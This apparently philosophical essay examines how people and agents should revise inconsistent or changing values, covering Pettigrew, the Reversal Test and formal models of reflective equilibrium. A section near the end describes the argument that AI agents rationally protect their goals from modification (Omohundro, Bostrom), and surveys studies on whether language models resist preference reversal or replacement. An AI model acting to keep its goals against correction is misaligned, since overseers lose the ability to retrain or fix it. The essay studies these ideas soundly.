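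Nebel concludes that Erin's preference for painting may or may not be rational. Suppose she learns that she could succeed as a dancer after all. If she went back to dancing, she might lose her conception of herself as a painter. Nebel counts that conception as an existing thing of value, so Cohen's principle gives her some reason to stay with painting. But he thinks this reason may be very weak, and her reasons to dance may outweigh it.

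This seems right, though it gives little reason to keep values in general. Erin's reason depends on whether thinking of herself as a painter is worth preserving. If she had adopted the preference last week and had hardly painted, she would have little to lose.

### Integrity and agency

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that certain commitments give a person's life its character. In *Autonomy, Agency, and the Value of Enduring Beliefs*, Kawall quotes a summary of this view, according to which someone who abandons such a commitment loses her grip on what her life is about. Williams wrote that without desires and projects to propel him forward, it would be "unclear why I should go on at all".

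Deep commitments propel people forward, which is a strong reason to have some but a weaker reason to keep any particular one. A love of gardening could propel the violinist just as well. People who lose a vocation often have nothing to replace it and may suffer badly until they find something, but the drug would spare her that suffering. On the same view, integrity means acting on the motives that are most deeply one's own, so if her deepest motives changed, she would act with integrity by following the new ones.

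Kawall's own argument is about the endurance of beliefs. Kawall thinks beliefs are more like desires than acts, because beliefs and desires both stay with a person and help make her who she is. Epistemologists often compare forming a belief to an act, such as an archer hitting a target. But if students understand during a lecture why an argument is fallacious and have forgotten it two days later, something has gone wrong, even though they hit the target at the time.

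He argues that people also need lasting beliefs about what they value. Someone who kept forgetting her projects couldn't train for a marathon. If she forgot her friends from one day to the next, she would meet them as strangers. She also couldn't act on her best judgement about what to do if she forgot it within minutes.

This shows that an agent's values must last long enough to guide her. Training for a marathon may take months and a friendship takes years, but neither requires her to care about the same things for life. Kawall's argument also concerns forgetting, and a person who changes her mind after reflection hasn't forgotten anything.

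Some of the accounts of agency that Kawall draws on require people to be able to change. Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and either identify with them or change them in the light of higher-order values (values about which desires to have). Kawall also mentions someone who pushes himself into medical school without realising that his wish to be a doctor comes entirely from his parents' indoctrination. His life might become more authentic if he gave up that ambition.

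Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives an example of a higher-order value that favours change. Giang values seriousness in everything from films to conversations with friends. He wants to keep preferring seriousness, but to value it slightly less and frivolity a little more. His friend Gail strikes the right balance, and he is sure that spending more time with her would make him more like her. If he does so, he will be acting on his higher-order value to weaken his preference for seriousness.

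People can also admire someone's integrity because he is willing to change. *On the Value of Changing Your Mind* quotes Nussbaum's praise of the philosopher Hilary Putnam for his openness to criticism. Putnam admired Rudolf Carnap, who had "an aura of integrity" and stressed that he had changed his mind more than once. These changes of philosophical opinion may have left both men's deepest values untouched. They might have shown less integrity if they had protected their opinions and stopped caring about good arguments.

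A subjectivist could use this work on autonomy to answer the objection from oppression. John Christman, whom Kawall also quotes, holds that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the influences that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted them had she attended to them. Her judgement about those influences must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Many adaptive preferences would fail this test, but those of a woman whose upbringing taught her to approve of it might pass. An objectivist can still say that domination is bad for her, regardless of how she came to want it.

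Bad values are a problem even when nobody has been oppressed. Suppose a man has organised his life around ruining a rival's family. He would lose his sense of who he is if he gave up the feud, so the argument from integrity seems to imply that he has a reason to continue. Cohen's principle doesn't, because the man's hatred isn't valuable. A defender of integrity could say that the reason exists but is heavily outweighed. It seems better to say that the man needs a purpose and could find another one. In either case, what he ought to do depends on what he values, and already valuing it does very little to justify continuing.

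### How much weight past, present and future values deserve

In his book, Pettigrew asks which values a person should use when she knows that hers have changed or will change. He treats her as a group whose members are her selves at different times. A project page at the University of Bristol compares this with combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level. The method is to take a weighted average of her values at different times, so she has to decide how much weight each self deserves. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* suggests that the present self must take future values into account but may be permitted to give its own a bit more weight.

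Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, so it would frustrate her as she is now. But the job would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her with her current values.

Suppose police work is worth 4 by her present values and 9 by the values it would give her. Conservation is worth 8, and her values would stay the same if she chose it. If her present values get a weight of w and her later values get the rest, police work scores

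4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

This is less than 8 whenever w, the weight given to her present values, is more than 1/5. In that case she should choose conservation, which also keeps her values as they are. But the calculation favours whichever values she starts with. If she had already become a conformist police officer, she could use the same reasoning to justify staying in the police.

Giving all the weight to later values also has problems. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and married if she doesn't. She can't follow the values she will end up with, because neither choice will match them.

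A person can also bind her future self to her present values. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension payments to charity, although he knows he will prefer to give the money to his children once he retires. Spohn describes two rules for such cases. Under sophisticated choice, a person predicts what her later selves will choose and picks the best option given that prediction. Under resolute choice, she settles their decisions now.

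Spohn thinks each rule is reasonable in some cases, but that the usual models can't be used to determine which, because they describe only what a person believes and wants at each stage and what she can do. Ulysses seems right to have himself tied to the mast before he hears the sirens, but a student of twenty seems wrong to commit her sixty-year-old self to her present taste in music. An objectivist could explain the difference by saying that the sirens corrupt Ulysses' judgement, whereas the student's new taste may be as good as her old one, but a subjectivist needs another explanation.

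Past values raise a different question, because a person no longer holds them. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed, he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his past values still count. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has those values and is merely tempted to act against them. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who is moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and converts while she expects to live for many years. Soon afterwards she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. This seems permissible, because her values have really changed.

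Pettigrew argues that past values can still matter when earlier selves have made sacrifices. Roshni's grandmother, who has died, gave up much of her time to educate Roshni and wanted her to go to university. Roshni may reasonably give that wish some weight. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, but two weeks ago she stopped caring about music and became devoted to physics. Her work at school has earned her a place to study it. When friends invite her to join a band, Pettigrew thinks she may likewise give some weight to the values of the earlier selves who made those sacrifices.

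A critic can reply that Roshni's grandmother kept her wish until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's earlier selves also kept its values until it ceased to exist. This answer depends on seeing Blandine as a series of selves. Someone who sees her as one person who changed her mind will think she can drop an old ambition just as she can cancel her own dinner reservation.

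Objectivists have another reason to treat the two cases differently. In Pettigrew's version of objectivism, a person's values are her estimates of how good things objectively are. Blandine's present estimates should already reflect whatever her earlier selves knew, while Roshni's may not reflect what her grandmother knew. Pettigrew objects that this reason makes the grandmother's sacrifices irrelevant, since her opinion would be equally good evidence without them. But an objectivist could presumably say that gratitude is also objectively good.

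Even if Pettigrew is right, Blandine's obligation to her earlier selves gives her a reason to join the band, but not to love music again. She could meet that obligation while caring only about physics.

### The Reversal Test applied to values

Bostrom and Ord designed the Reversal Test for judgements about consequences, and Nebel extends it to preferences in general. People can also apply it to the weights they give to the things they care about. Suppose the violinist has ten free hours a week and cares about music and her family in the ratio 6 to 4. She scores a week by

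6 × ln(hours of music) + 4 × ln(hours with her family).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as the hours increase, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Her score is highest when she divides her time in the same ratio as her weights. If her weights changed to 5 and 5, she would spend five hours on music, and if they changed to 7 and 3, she would spend seven. The table shows how each set of weights scores the three ways of dividing her week.

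| Weights for music and family | 5 hours of music, 5 with family | 6 hours of music, 4 with family | 7 hours of music, 3 with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 16.09 | 15.89 | 15.22 |
| 6 and 4 | 16.09 | 16.30 | 16.07 |
| 7 and 3 | 16.09 | 16.70 | 16.92 |

Judged by her present weights, in the middle row, her week would be worse if she cared either more or less about music. She therefore rejects a change in either direction, and she can explain why without any bias towards the status quo. But women with the weights in the other two rows could pass the test in the same way. If there are right weights, at most one of the three has them, so passing the test is no evidence that hers are right.

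When Bostrom and Ord asked whether people should become more intelligent, they assumed that the standard for good consequences stays the same as intelligence changes. In the violinist's case, the standard itself would change, so one would expect her to refuse whether her weights are good or bad. Giang is an exception because his higher-order value leads him to welcome a change in one direction.

A subjectivist may think there is nothing more for the violinist to be right about. An objectivist should be less comfortable, because she may suspect that her weights are wrong without knowing whether she cares too much about music or too little. She is then like someone who guesses that a jar holds 600 beans and is almost certain that the true number is different, but has no reason to raise or lower the guess until they learn more. The violinist could start learning more by asking her family whether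 four hours a week is enough.

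## Whether current values would choose the smallest repair

The violinist turned down every change to her weights because she scored each change by the weights she already had. Her values were consistent, so she could simply refuse to change. The job seeker, who prefers the archive to the bakery, the bakery to the clinic and the clinic to the archive, has to change something if she wants a ranking. But the violinist's reasoning also seems to tell her what kind of change to make:

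1. A person judges a change to her values by the values she has now.
2. The more her later values differ from her present ones, the worse her later choices will serve her present ones.
3. So if she has to change her values, she will prefer the smallest change that removes the inconsistency.

This argument assumes only that people want their present values to be realized and expect to act later on whatever values they have then. It doesn't require that having a value be a reason to keep it, or that existing things deserve preservation.

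If the violinist had to change how she weighs music against her family, the size of the change would be a fairly good guide to which one she would prefer. Her present weights are 6 for music and 4 for family. With weights of 7 and 3, she would choose a week that scores 16.07 by her present weights. With weights of 8 and 2, she would choose one that scores 15.25, so she prefers the smaller shift towards music. Even in her case, however, a smaller change is not always better. If she moved 1.9 points of weight from her family to music, she would choose a week that scores 15.37. If she moved 2 points from music to her family, the week would score 15.48. The slightly larger change is better by her present values because her score drops fastest when her family gets very little time.

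### Getting a verdict from inconsistent values

The first premise assumes that a person can use her present values to choose between possible changes, and the job seeker may not be able to. Three of her repairs each reverse a single comparison. One would send her to the archive, one to the bakery and one to the clinic. Suppose she compares them by which job she would rather end up in. Her preferences among the repairs then form the same cycle as her preferences among the jobs. She prefers the archive repair to the bakery repair, the bakery repair to the clinic repair, and the clinic repair to the archive repair.

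She could instead count how many of her comparisons each repair keeps, which is Grüne-Yanoff's measure. With three jobs, it rules out needless reversals but leaves the three single reversals tied.

She could also weigh the comparisons by how much they matter to her. Suppose she would give up £10 a week to work in the archive rather than the bakery, but only £1 a week to have the bakery rather than the clinic, or the clinic rather than the archive. Reversing "archive over bakery" then loses £10 a week, and reversing either of the others loses £1, so two repairs tie for smallest.

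These numbers can't measure how much better one job is than another. If each job had a value of its own, the differences around the circle would cancel out:

(archive − bakery) + (bakery − clinic) + (clinic − archive) = 0.

Hers add up to 12. The numbers therefore describe how strongly she holds each comparison, and to use them she has to trust the strength of her preferences even though she knows she can't keep them all. That seems reasonable, since how much she cares about something, which counting ignores, is as much a part of her present values as the fact that she cares about it.

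A more cautious method is to consult only the preferences that aren't part of any contradiction. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, define these as the "cycle-free part". In their model, an agent with a consistent ranking must accept a new preference from an authoritative source and keep every old comparison that the new one doesn't make part of a cycle. Similarly, Grüne-Yanoff's principle of conservatism protects a preference only if it is consistent with the person's other preferences.

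This method can help when the job seeker has other settled preferences that bear on the choice. If she firmly wants to stay near her mother, and only the clinic is nearby, she has a reason to choose the repair that sends her there. But each of the three comparisons in the circle contradicts the other two taken together, so Grüne-Yanoff's principle protects none of them.

### A fourth job

Suppose she hears of a job at a dockyard. She prefers the bakery to the dockyard and the dockyard to the archive, and she has never compared the dockyard with the clinic. She assigns an importance of 10 to "archive over bakery" and 1 to each of her other four comparisons.

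Her preferences now contain two circles, one through the archive, the bakery and the clinic, and the other through the archive, the bakery and the dockyard. "Archive over bakery" belongs to both, so reversing it fixes both. Otherwise, she has to reverse at least one other comparison in each circle. The table shows six of her possible repairs. Where two jobs share a place, she still hasn't compared them.

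| Comparisons she reverses | New ranking, best first | Number reversed | Importance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive over bakery | bakery; clinic and dockyard; archive | 1 | 10 |
| bakery over clinic, bakery over dockyard | clinic and dockyard; archive; bakery | 2 | 2 |
| bakery over clinic, dockyard over archive | clinic; archive; bakery; dockyard | 2 | 2 |
| clinic over archive, bakery over dockyard | dockyard; archive; bakery; clinic | 2 | 2 |
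| clinic over archive, dockyard over archive | archive; bakery; clinic and dockyard | 2 | 2 |
| all except archive over bakery | archive; clinic and dockyard; bakery | 4 | 4 |

If she counts reversals, she should make the single reversal and take the bakery job. If she weighs them, she should choose one of the four repairs that lose 2, none of which puts the bakery first. She can settle her five comparisons consistently in 18 ways. The nine that keep "archive over bakery" lose between 2 and 4, and the nine that reverse it lose between 10 and 12, so even reversing all four minor comparisons loses less than reversing the major one.

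If she consults only the consistent part of her preferences, she learns nothing, because every one of the five comparisons belongs to a circle.

After weighing, she still has four tied repairs, and they lead to different jobs. She could try to break the tie by avoiding new preferences as well as lost ones. That would rule out two repairs, because they make her rank the clinic against the dockyard, which she had never done. But of the remaining two, one puts the archive first and the other puts it below both the clinic and the dockyard.

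Haret and Wallner treat ties differently. In their procedure, an agent ranks her comparisons and works down the ranking one level at a time. She keeps everything on a level if that creates no circle, and otherwise keeps nothing on it. If the job seeker adapted this procedure, she would keep "archive over bakery", find that she couldn't keep the other four together, and withdraw them all. She would avoid an arbitrary choice, but she would give up four comparisons when she could have kept two, and she would know only that she prefers the archive to the bakery.

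Weighing doesn't always favour the repair with more reversals. Suppose she hears of more jobs like the clinic and the dockyard, each of which she ranks below the bakery and above the archive, with an importance of 1 for each comparison. If there are *n* such jobs, keeping "archive over bakery" means reversing at least *n* minor comparisons, with a total importance of at least *n*. Once there are 11, reversing "archive over bakery" alone is better on both measures. Someone who worked down the levels would still protect "archive over bakery", however many jobs there were. This is the same fault that Doyle found in protecting one top-ranked belief by giving up a thousand others.

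### When different values serve present ones worse

Whether the second premise is true depends on how "differ" is measured. If it is measured by the number of comparisons changed, the premise is false. By that measure, the repair with one reversal changes the job seeker's preferences least, but it loses five times as much of what matters to her as the best repairs with two reversals.

If we measure difference by importance, the premise is much easier to defend, but mainly because "differs more" then means "loses more of what she cares about". The conclusion becomes that she should choose the repair that loses the least of what she cares about. This is sensible, but it can require her to change more of her preferences than another repair would.

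Even importance can be a poor guide to how well her later values will serve her present ones, because those values make a difference only through the choices she makes. Suppose employers offer her jobs two at a time. The archive and the bakery come up together with chance *p*, and each of the other four pairs she has compared comes up with chance *q*. Her expected loss is 10*p* if she reverses "archive over bakery" and 2*q* if she makes one of the four repairs with two reversals. The single reversal is therefore better if

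10*p* < 2*q*, or *p* < *q*/5.

So a comparison can matter a great deal to her and still be the best one to give up, if she will rarely have to act on it. If the archive stops hiring altogether, she can reverse "archive over bakery", or both "clinic over archive" and "dockyard over archive". The second repair is larger, but neither would lead her to make a choice that her present values would condemn.

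### Why needless reversals don't help

One part of the argument holds for any positive measure of importance. Suppose the job seeker cares only about the comparisons she already holds, gives each of them some positive importance, and measures a repair's loss by adding up the importance of everything it reverses. Write *L*(*R*) for the loss from reversing a set of comparisons *R*. Now suppose *R* removes every circle, but so would a smaller set *S* made up of only some of the same reversals. Then

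*L*(*R*) − *L*(*S*) = the total importance of the comparisons in *R* but not in *S*.

Each of those comparisons has positive importance, so the difference is greater than zero and *S* is the better repair. Her best repair therefore never includes a reversal she could have left out. For example, reversing everything except "archive over bakery" loses 4, and it contains all four of the repairs that lose only 2.

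This result is weaker than "make the fewest changes" because it doesn't help her compare two repairs when neither contains the other, such as reversing "archive over bakery" versus reversing both "bakery over clinic" and "bakery over dockyard". But it makes thorough reorganisation hard to justify from her present comparisons alone. If she rebuilds her ranking from scratch and reverses comparisons she could have kept, she will do worse than if she had stopped earlier, unless one of the proof's assumptions is false.

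The importance of a comparison might not be positive. A smoker may prefer having a cigarette after lunch to going without, but wish he didn't. He would be glad to reverse this preference even if it contradicted nothing, because he has a higher-order value that counts against it.

Importance might also not be additive. One reason can support several preferences, as it did for the diner comparing two similar restaurants with a third. Suppose the job seeker prefers the bakery to both the clinic and the dockyard only because those two involve night shifts. If she reverses just one of these preferences, her preferences no longer make sense to her, and she counts that as a further loss of 3. Reversing "bakery over clinic" and "dockyard over archive" would then lose 5. Reversing "bakery over dockyard" as well would reduce the total loss to 3, so a reversal that consistency didn't require would improve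 the repair.

She might also care about something besides the comparisons she holds, such as the effort of changing her mind. If each reversal takes effort equivalent to *e* points of importance, the total loss is 10 + *e* for the single reversal and 2 + 2*e* for the best repairs with two reversals. The single reversal is then better only when *e* is greater than 8. Effort doesn't favour the reorganisation with four reversals unless changing everything at once is easier than changing things one by one. That reorganisation would have to give her something she values more than the extra 2 points of importance it loses, such as a ranking that follows from one principle.

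An objectivist can add that some of the job seeker's comparisons may be wrong. If "archive over bakery" is a mistake, she may do better to reverse it, however strongly she holds it. But the reason to reverse it would come from what the jobs are like, and her present comparisons would count against doing so.

### Preserving goals

A version of the argument from current values is well known in writing on artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is, from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted, so its original goal gives it a strong reason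 to prevent the change.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to promote them in future if it still has them. He calls this "goal-content integrity". Final goals are the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will often change its other goals as it learns more about how to achieve its final ones.

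Both writers allow exceptions:

- **Goals about goals.** An agent might want to become the kind of agent that values compassion. Omohundro's example is more artificial: a system that wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it.
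- **Commitments.** An agent might start to value retaliation for its own sake and let others see this, so that its threats deter them. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman. Bostrom's example is an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it.
- **Other people's preferences.** Bostrom adds that others may care what an agent's goals are, which can give it a reason to change them.

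The commitment cases are counterexamples to the second premise, because the agent's new values serve its old ones better by being different.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, adds cases where an agent faces something worse than a change of goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed. Like the job seeker, these agents have to accept some change, and they choose one that keeps part of what they wanted.

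An agent that judges a repair by its current goals wants to limit the damage to those goals, which may have little to do with the size of the edit. Suppose a chess robot must choose between spending a tenth of its time on draughts and trying to lose its chess games. Adding the rules of draughts to its program might take thousands of lines, while replacing "win" with "lose" might take one. Given its present goal of winning at chess, the robot should still choose the draughts.

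If an agent's goals conflict, whether the argument applies depends on the kind of conflict. A robot that wants to play both chess and draughts can't do both at once, but a utility function can set a trade-off between them, as the violinist's did between music and her family. The argument therefore applies to the robot.

The job seeker's conflict is different, because no utility function fits her preferences. Such a function would have to give the archive a higher number than the bakery, the bakery a higher number than the clinic, and the clinic a higher number than the archive. She therefore has no utility function to protect until she repairs her preferences.

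On Omohundro's account, such agents would first make their preferences consistent and then protect them. Others could exploit their circular preferences, as a trader could exploit the job seeker's. He argues that economic competition and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that rivals are currently exploiting, but that a self-improving system would have an incentive to remove all of them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

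This gives the job seeker a reason to make some repair, but not a reason to choose a particular one, because any of her 18 options would stop her going round in circles. Omohundro also remarks that an agent made of many parts is often irrational as a whole because its individually rational parts conflict. If so, each part may favour a different repair, and the argument provides no way to settle the disagreement.

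Bostrom is less sure that an agent has to become consistent at all. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can lose money to a bookmaker who exploits this, but if she never meets one, or never bets, she may lose little and save some effort. He makes this point about beliefs, and it seems to apply to preferences too. A job seeker who will choose only once, between two jobs, may never need to fix her circular preferences. About goals, Bostrom says only that they can be inconsistent and that some people might want to modify a few of theirs to reduce the inconsistency.

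The argument does support one limited kind of conservatism for an agent with conflicting goals. She has a reason to leave alone any goals that aren't involved in the conflict during the repair, because changing them would usually serve them worse. This agrees with the result about needless reversals. She still has to decide how to weigh the goals that do conflict.

Goal preservation also makes the choice of repair harder to undo. Suppose the job seeker breaks the tie between her four best repairs by drawing lots. Any of the four would give her a consistent ranking, which she would then have the usual reason to keep. She therefore has a reason to wait if she doesn't have to act yet. She may learn something about the jobs that would break the tie, but if she has already drawn lots, she may resist changing her ranking in response.

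Recent experiments have tested whether language models favour keeping their values. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated models' utilities from forced choices between outcomes, some of which involved a later reversal of one of the model's preferences. Larger models were more averse to losing their stronger preferences, although the researchers caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting change. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that the answer depends heavily on the options. In one scenario, five models chose to give a successor their own preferences in 98 per cent of responses. In another, they could choose a successor that follows its human operator, and did so in 96 per cent. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own standing instructions. Honesty, clarity and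 curiosity remained among their stated values, even after more than 100 revisions in one case, but he measured only the content of the instructions, not the models' behaviour. Models may also lack coherent values to keep. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, improved an outcome step by step and checked whether models remained at least as likely to choose it over a fixed alternative. GPT-5.4, with reasoning on, passed only 58.6 per cent of these tests. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences shift substantially with the setting in which people use them, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, warn that coherent stated preferences may not affect behaviour elsewhere. The tests by Mazeika and colleagues and by Hao and Ho asked about reversing or replacing preferences, so they provide little evidence about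 whether a model with conflicting preferences would choose a small repair over a large one.

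## Small repairs and thorough reorganisation in reflective equilibrium

The job seeker can justify a needless reversal only if she values something besides the comparisons she already holds. Many moral philosophers also value having principles that explain their particular judgements. They adjust principles and judgements to each other until the two agree, a state that the political philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Rawls described two versions of the method, which differ in how much a person's views may change.

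### Rawls's two versions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed, isn't scared or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose. In the narrow version, she looks for principles that match these judgements and changes the judgements only to smooth out "certain irregularities". In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly accept, together with the philosophical arguments for it. Rawls wrote that her sense of justice then "may or may not undergo a radical shift". He doubted that anybody could finish the wide version, and compared his own theory of justice with only a few rivals.

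Suppose a woman thinks it wrong to lie to friends, customers and judges, but fine to lie to the tax office. In the narrow version, she would probably adopt the principle that lying is wrong and give up her exception for the tax office. In the wide version, she would also have to consider the principle that lying is wrong only when it does harm. If the arguments for it persuaded her, she might change her mind about many lies to friends and customers as well.

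The narrow version is close to minimal repair, but it can require slightly more. The woman's four opinions about lying don't contradict each other, and she gives one up only because it conflicts with a principle. The wide version permits a thorough reorganisation but doesn't require one, since she may consider all the rival principles and still keep her old views.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's starting judgements deserve any priority in wide reflective equilibrium. Catherine Elgin gives the initially tenable ones a presumption in their favour, much as Chisholm did for beliefs, but it is fairly weak, since other considerations can dislodge them. Michael DePaul gives starting judgements no priority, so on his view a person could undergo a moral conversion after reading Marx or Nietzsche.

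### A score for judgements and theories

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn the method into a formal model. The model covers only narrow reflective equilibrium, because it has no separate place for background theories, but it can still lead to large changes.

The model starts with a pool of sentences on some topic, together with their negations, and a list of arguments that fixes which sentences follow from which. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They can conflict indirectly, but she never accepts a sentence and its own negation. Her theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool. She begins with some initial commitments and any theory she likes, and then repeats two steps:

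1. She keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score.
2. She keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score.

She stops when neither step changes anything. The score is

Z = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set *a* at 0.35, *s* at 0.55 and *f* at 0.10. Each of the three measures equals 1 − *x*², with a different *x* for each:

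- **Account** is the fit between theory and commitments. Here *x* is the number of disagreements between them, divided by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations). A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as 1, and an implication she hasn't accepted counts as 0.3.
- **Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. Here *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.
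- **Faithfulness** is closeness to where she started. Here *x* is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences in the pool. New commitments cost nothing.

There are two reasons for including faithfulness to initial commitments. The first, a form of epistemic conservatism, is that these commitments may have some credibility of their own. The second is that someone who moves too far from them has changed the subject. This second reason could appeal to a person who does not think that holding a belief counts in its favour.

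Beisbart and colleagues use sentences without content, but their most revealing example is easier to follow if we add some. Suppose a woman makes five judgements and has not yet accepted either of two principles that bear on them.

| Her judgement | "Always keep promises" | "Always do the most good" |
|---|---|---|
| She should keep a promise to a friend who has since died | implies it | leaves it open |
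| She should keep a dinner date, though she would do more good at a shelter | implies it | contradicts it |
| She should repay a loan to a neighbour in need | implies it | implies it |
| She should break a promise to get an injured stranger to hospital | contradicts it | implies it |
| She should give to famine relief | leaves it open | implies it |

Her judgements are consistent, so someone who only wanted to remove contradictions would leave all five alone. According to the score, she should do something else. The two principles do equally well, so she picks between them at random. If she picks "always do the most good", she takes the following steps.

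| Step | What she changes | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts a theory with two principles: do the most good, and keep the promise to the dead friend | 0.970 |
| 2 | Reverses her judgement about the dinner and accepts the rest of what the theory implies | 0.987 |
| 3 | Removes the promise to the dead friend from her principles | 0.991 |
| 4 | Gives up her judgement about that promise | 0.992 |

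She ends with one principle and gives up two of her five judgements. She could have kept all five by treating each as a principle, and her theory would then have fitted them perfectly. But a theory with five principles is so unsystematic that the score would have been only 0.82. Quine thought a scientist would accept a large disturbance for a big enough gain in simplicity, and the weights in this model determine how big the gain has to be.

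A critic could fairly say that her reasoning has led her to give up some sensible opinions. Most people think they should keep dinner dates but break promises in emergencies, and they don't feel they must choose between the two principles. The result depends heavily on the measure of systematicity, which counts principles regardless of how plausible they are. The model also gives all her initial commitments equal weight, although Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add different weights.

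### What the weight on faithfulness does

Critics such as Richard Brandt complain that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights, and that giving more weight to faithfulness makes the method more conservative. The formula gives different results for the same five judgements when the weights change.

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Judgements she gives up | Where she ends |
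|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | the dinner and the dead friend | everything fits one principle |
| 0.30, 0.55, 0.15 | the dinner | one judgement is left that her principle doesn't support |
| 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 | none | she accepts a principle that contradicts one of her judgements |

The first two rows differ by a shift of only 0.05 in the weights. Once "always do the most good" is her only principle, two of her old judgements don't fit it. Because the formula squares the number of disagreements, two disagreements of the same kind carry four times the penalty of one. With the original weights, the penalty is 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 for giving up both judgements and 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 for giving up one and keeping the other, so she gives up both. With the weights in the second row, the penalties are 0.60 and 0.45, so she keeps one.

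The last row shows a problem for conservatives. She started with consistent judgements and kept them all, but faithfulness doesn't penalise adding new commitments, so she also accepted the principle that she should always do the most good. That principle is inconsistent with her belief that she should go to the dinner. An agent who gives enough weight to her old commitments may therefore fail to repair an inconsistency, or even create one.

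Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model alongside three variants. Two of the variants replace 1 − *x*² with 1 − *x*, so that each disagreement lowers the score by the same amount however many others there are. An appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, proves that the outcome then shifts abruptly where the weights of account and faithfulness are equal. If account outweighs faithfulness, the best state always achieves account in full, meaning that the theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else. If faithfulness outweighs account, the best state always achieves faithfulness in full, so the agent keeps all her initial commitments, including any inconsistency among them. In either case, the best state can still vary with the weights. The shift is more gradual in the squared version, but Freivogel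 and Cacean point out that no reason was given for the squaring in the original model.

### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran their process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of the runs, the agent reached a state with the highest possible score, and in 75 per cent of those, her theory implied exactly what she was committed to. When they instead varied the weights at random over 500 runs, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. An agent can miss the best state because she never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time.

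Beisbart and colleagues had used a pool of 14 sentences, counting negations, and Freivogel and Cacean varied the size from 12 to 18. According to their *Summary*, perfect fit between theory and commitments was rather rare overall, but the agents' final commitments were consistent often enough to be satisfactory. They were consistent most often when account outweighed faithfulness. Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which variant is best, because the results depended heavily on the weights, the size of the pool and the starting point.

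In the original model of reflective equilibrium, the agent may replace all her commitments at once. In the "local" variants, she changes her attitude to at most one sentence at each step. Local agents reached the best state less often, and their success fell as the pool of sentences grew. Repairing commitments one sentence at a time can make an agent miss a good revision that requires several changes together. Similarly, a parish that judges each small improvement separately may never begin to improve.

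But the large steps take a great deal of computation. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem that needs 25 sentences, not counting their negations. An agent can accept, reject or have no view on each, which gives 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments to compare at every adjustment. No person could do this, which strengthens the old argument from effort. People may have to make small changes even when a large one would be better, because they can't find the large one.

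Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the original model with two deliberately conservative methods in 11,250 set-ups. One method keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random, which is close to minimal repair. The other finds the smallest set of axioms for the initial commitments and accepts whatever follows from it. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, since the model did significantly better than these methods under some weightings, which gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity. However, one of the tests measured how far an agent moves from her starting point, and a large move is an improvement only if it is in the right direction.

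### What one principle is worth

An agent's own values could favour reorganisation if some of them played the role that systematicity plays in the score. Higher-order values are candidates for this role, but many of them call for small changes. Haret and Wallner connect their model of preference revision to earlier work on conflicts between a person's preferences and her preferences about them, including Harry Frankfurt's work on second-order volitions, which are desires about which desires should move one to act, and Richard Jeffrey's on weakness of will. In the model, the higher-order preference has priority, and the agent gives up no more of her other preferences than she has to. A smoker who wishes he didn't want a cigarette after lunch would reverse his preference for the cigarette and keep nearly all his other preferences.

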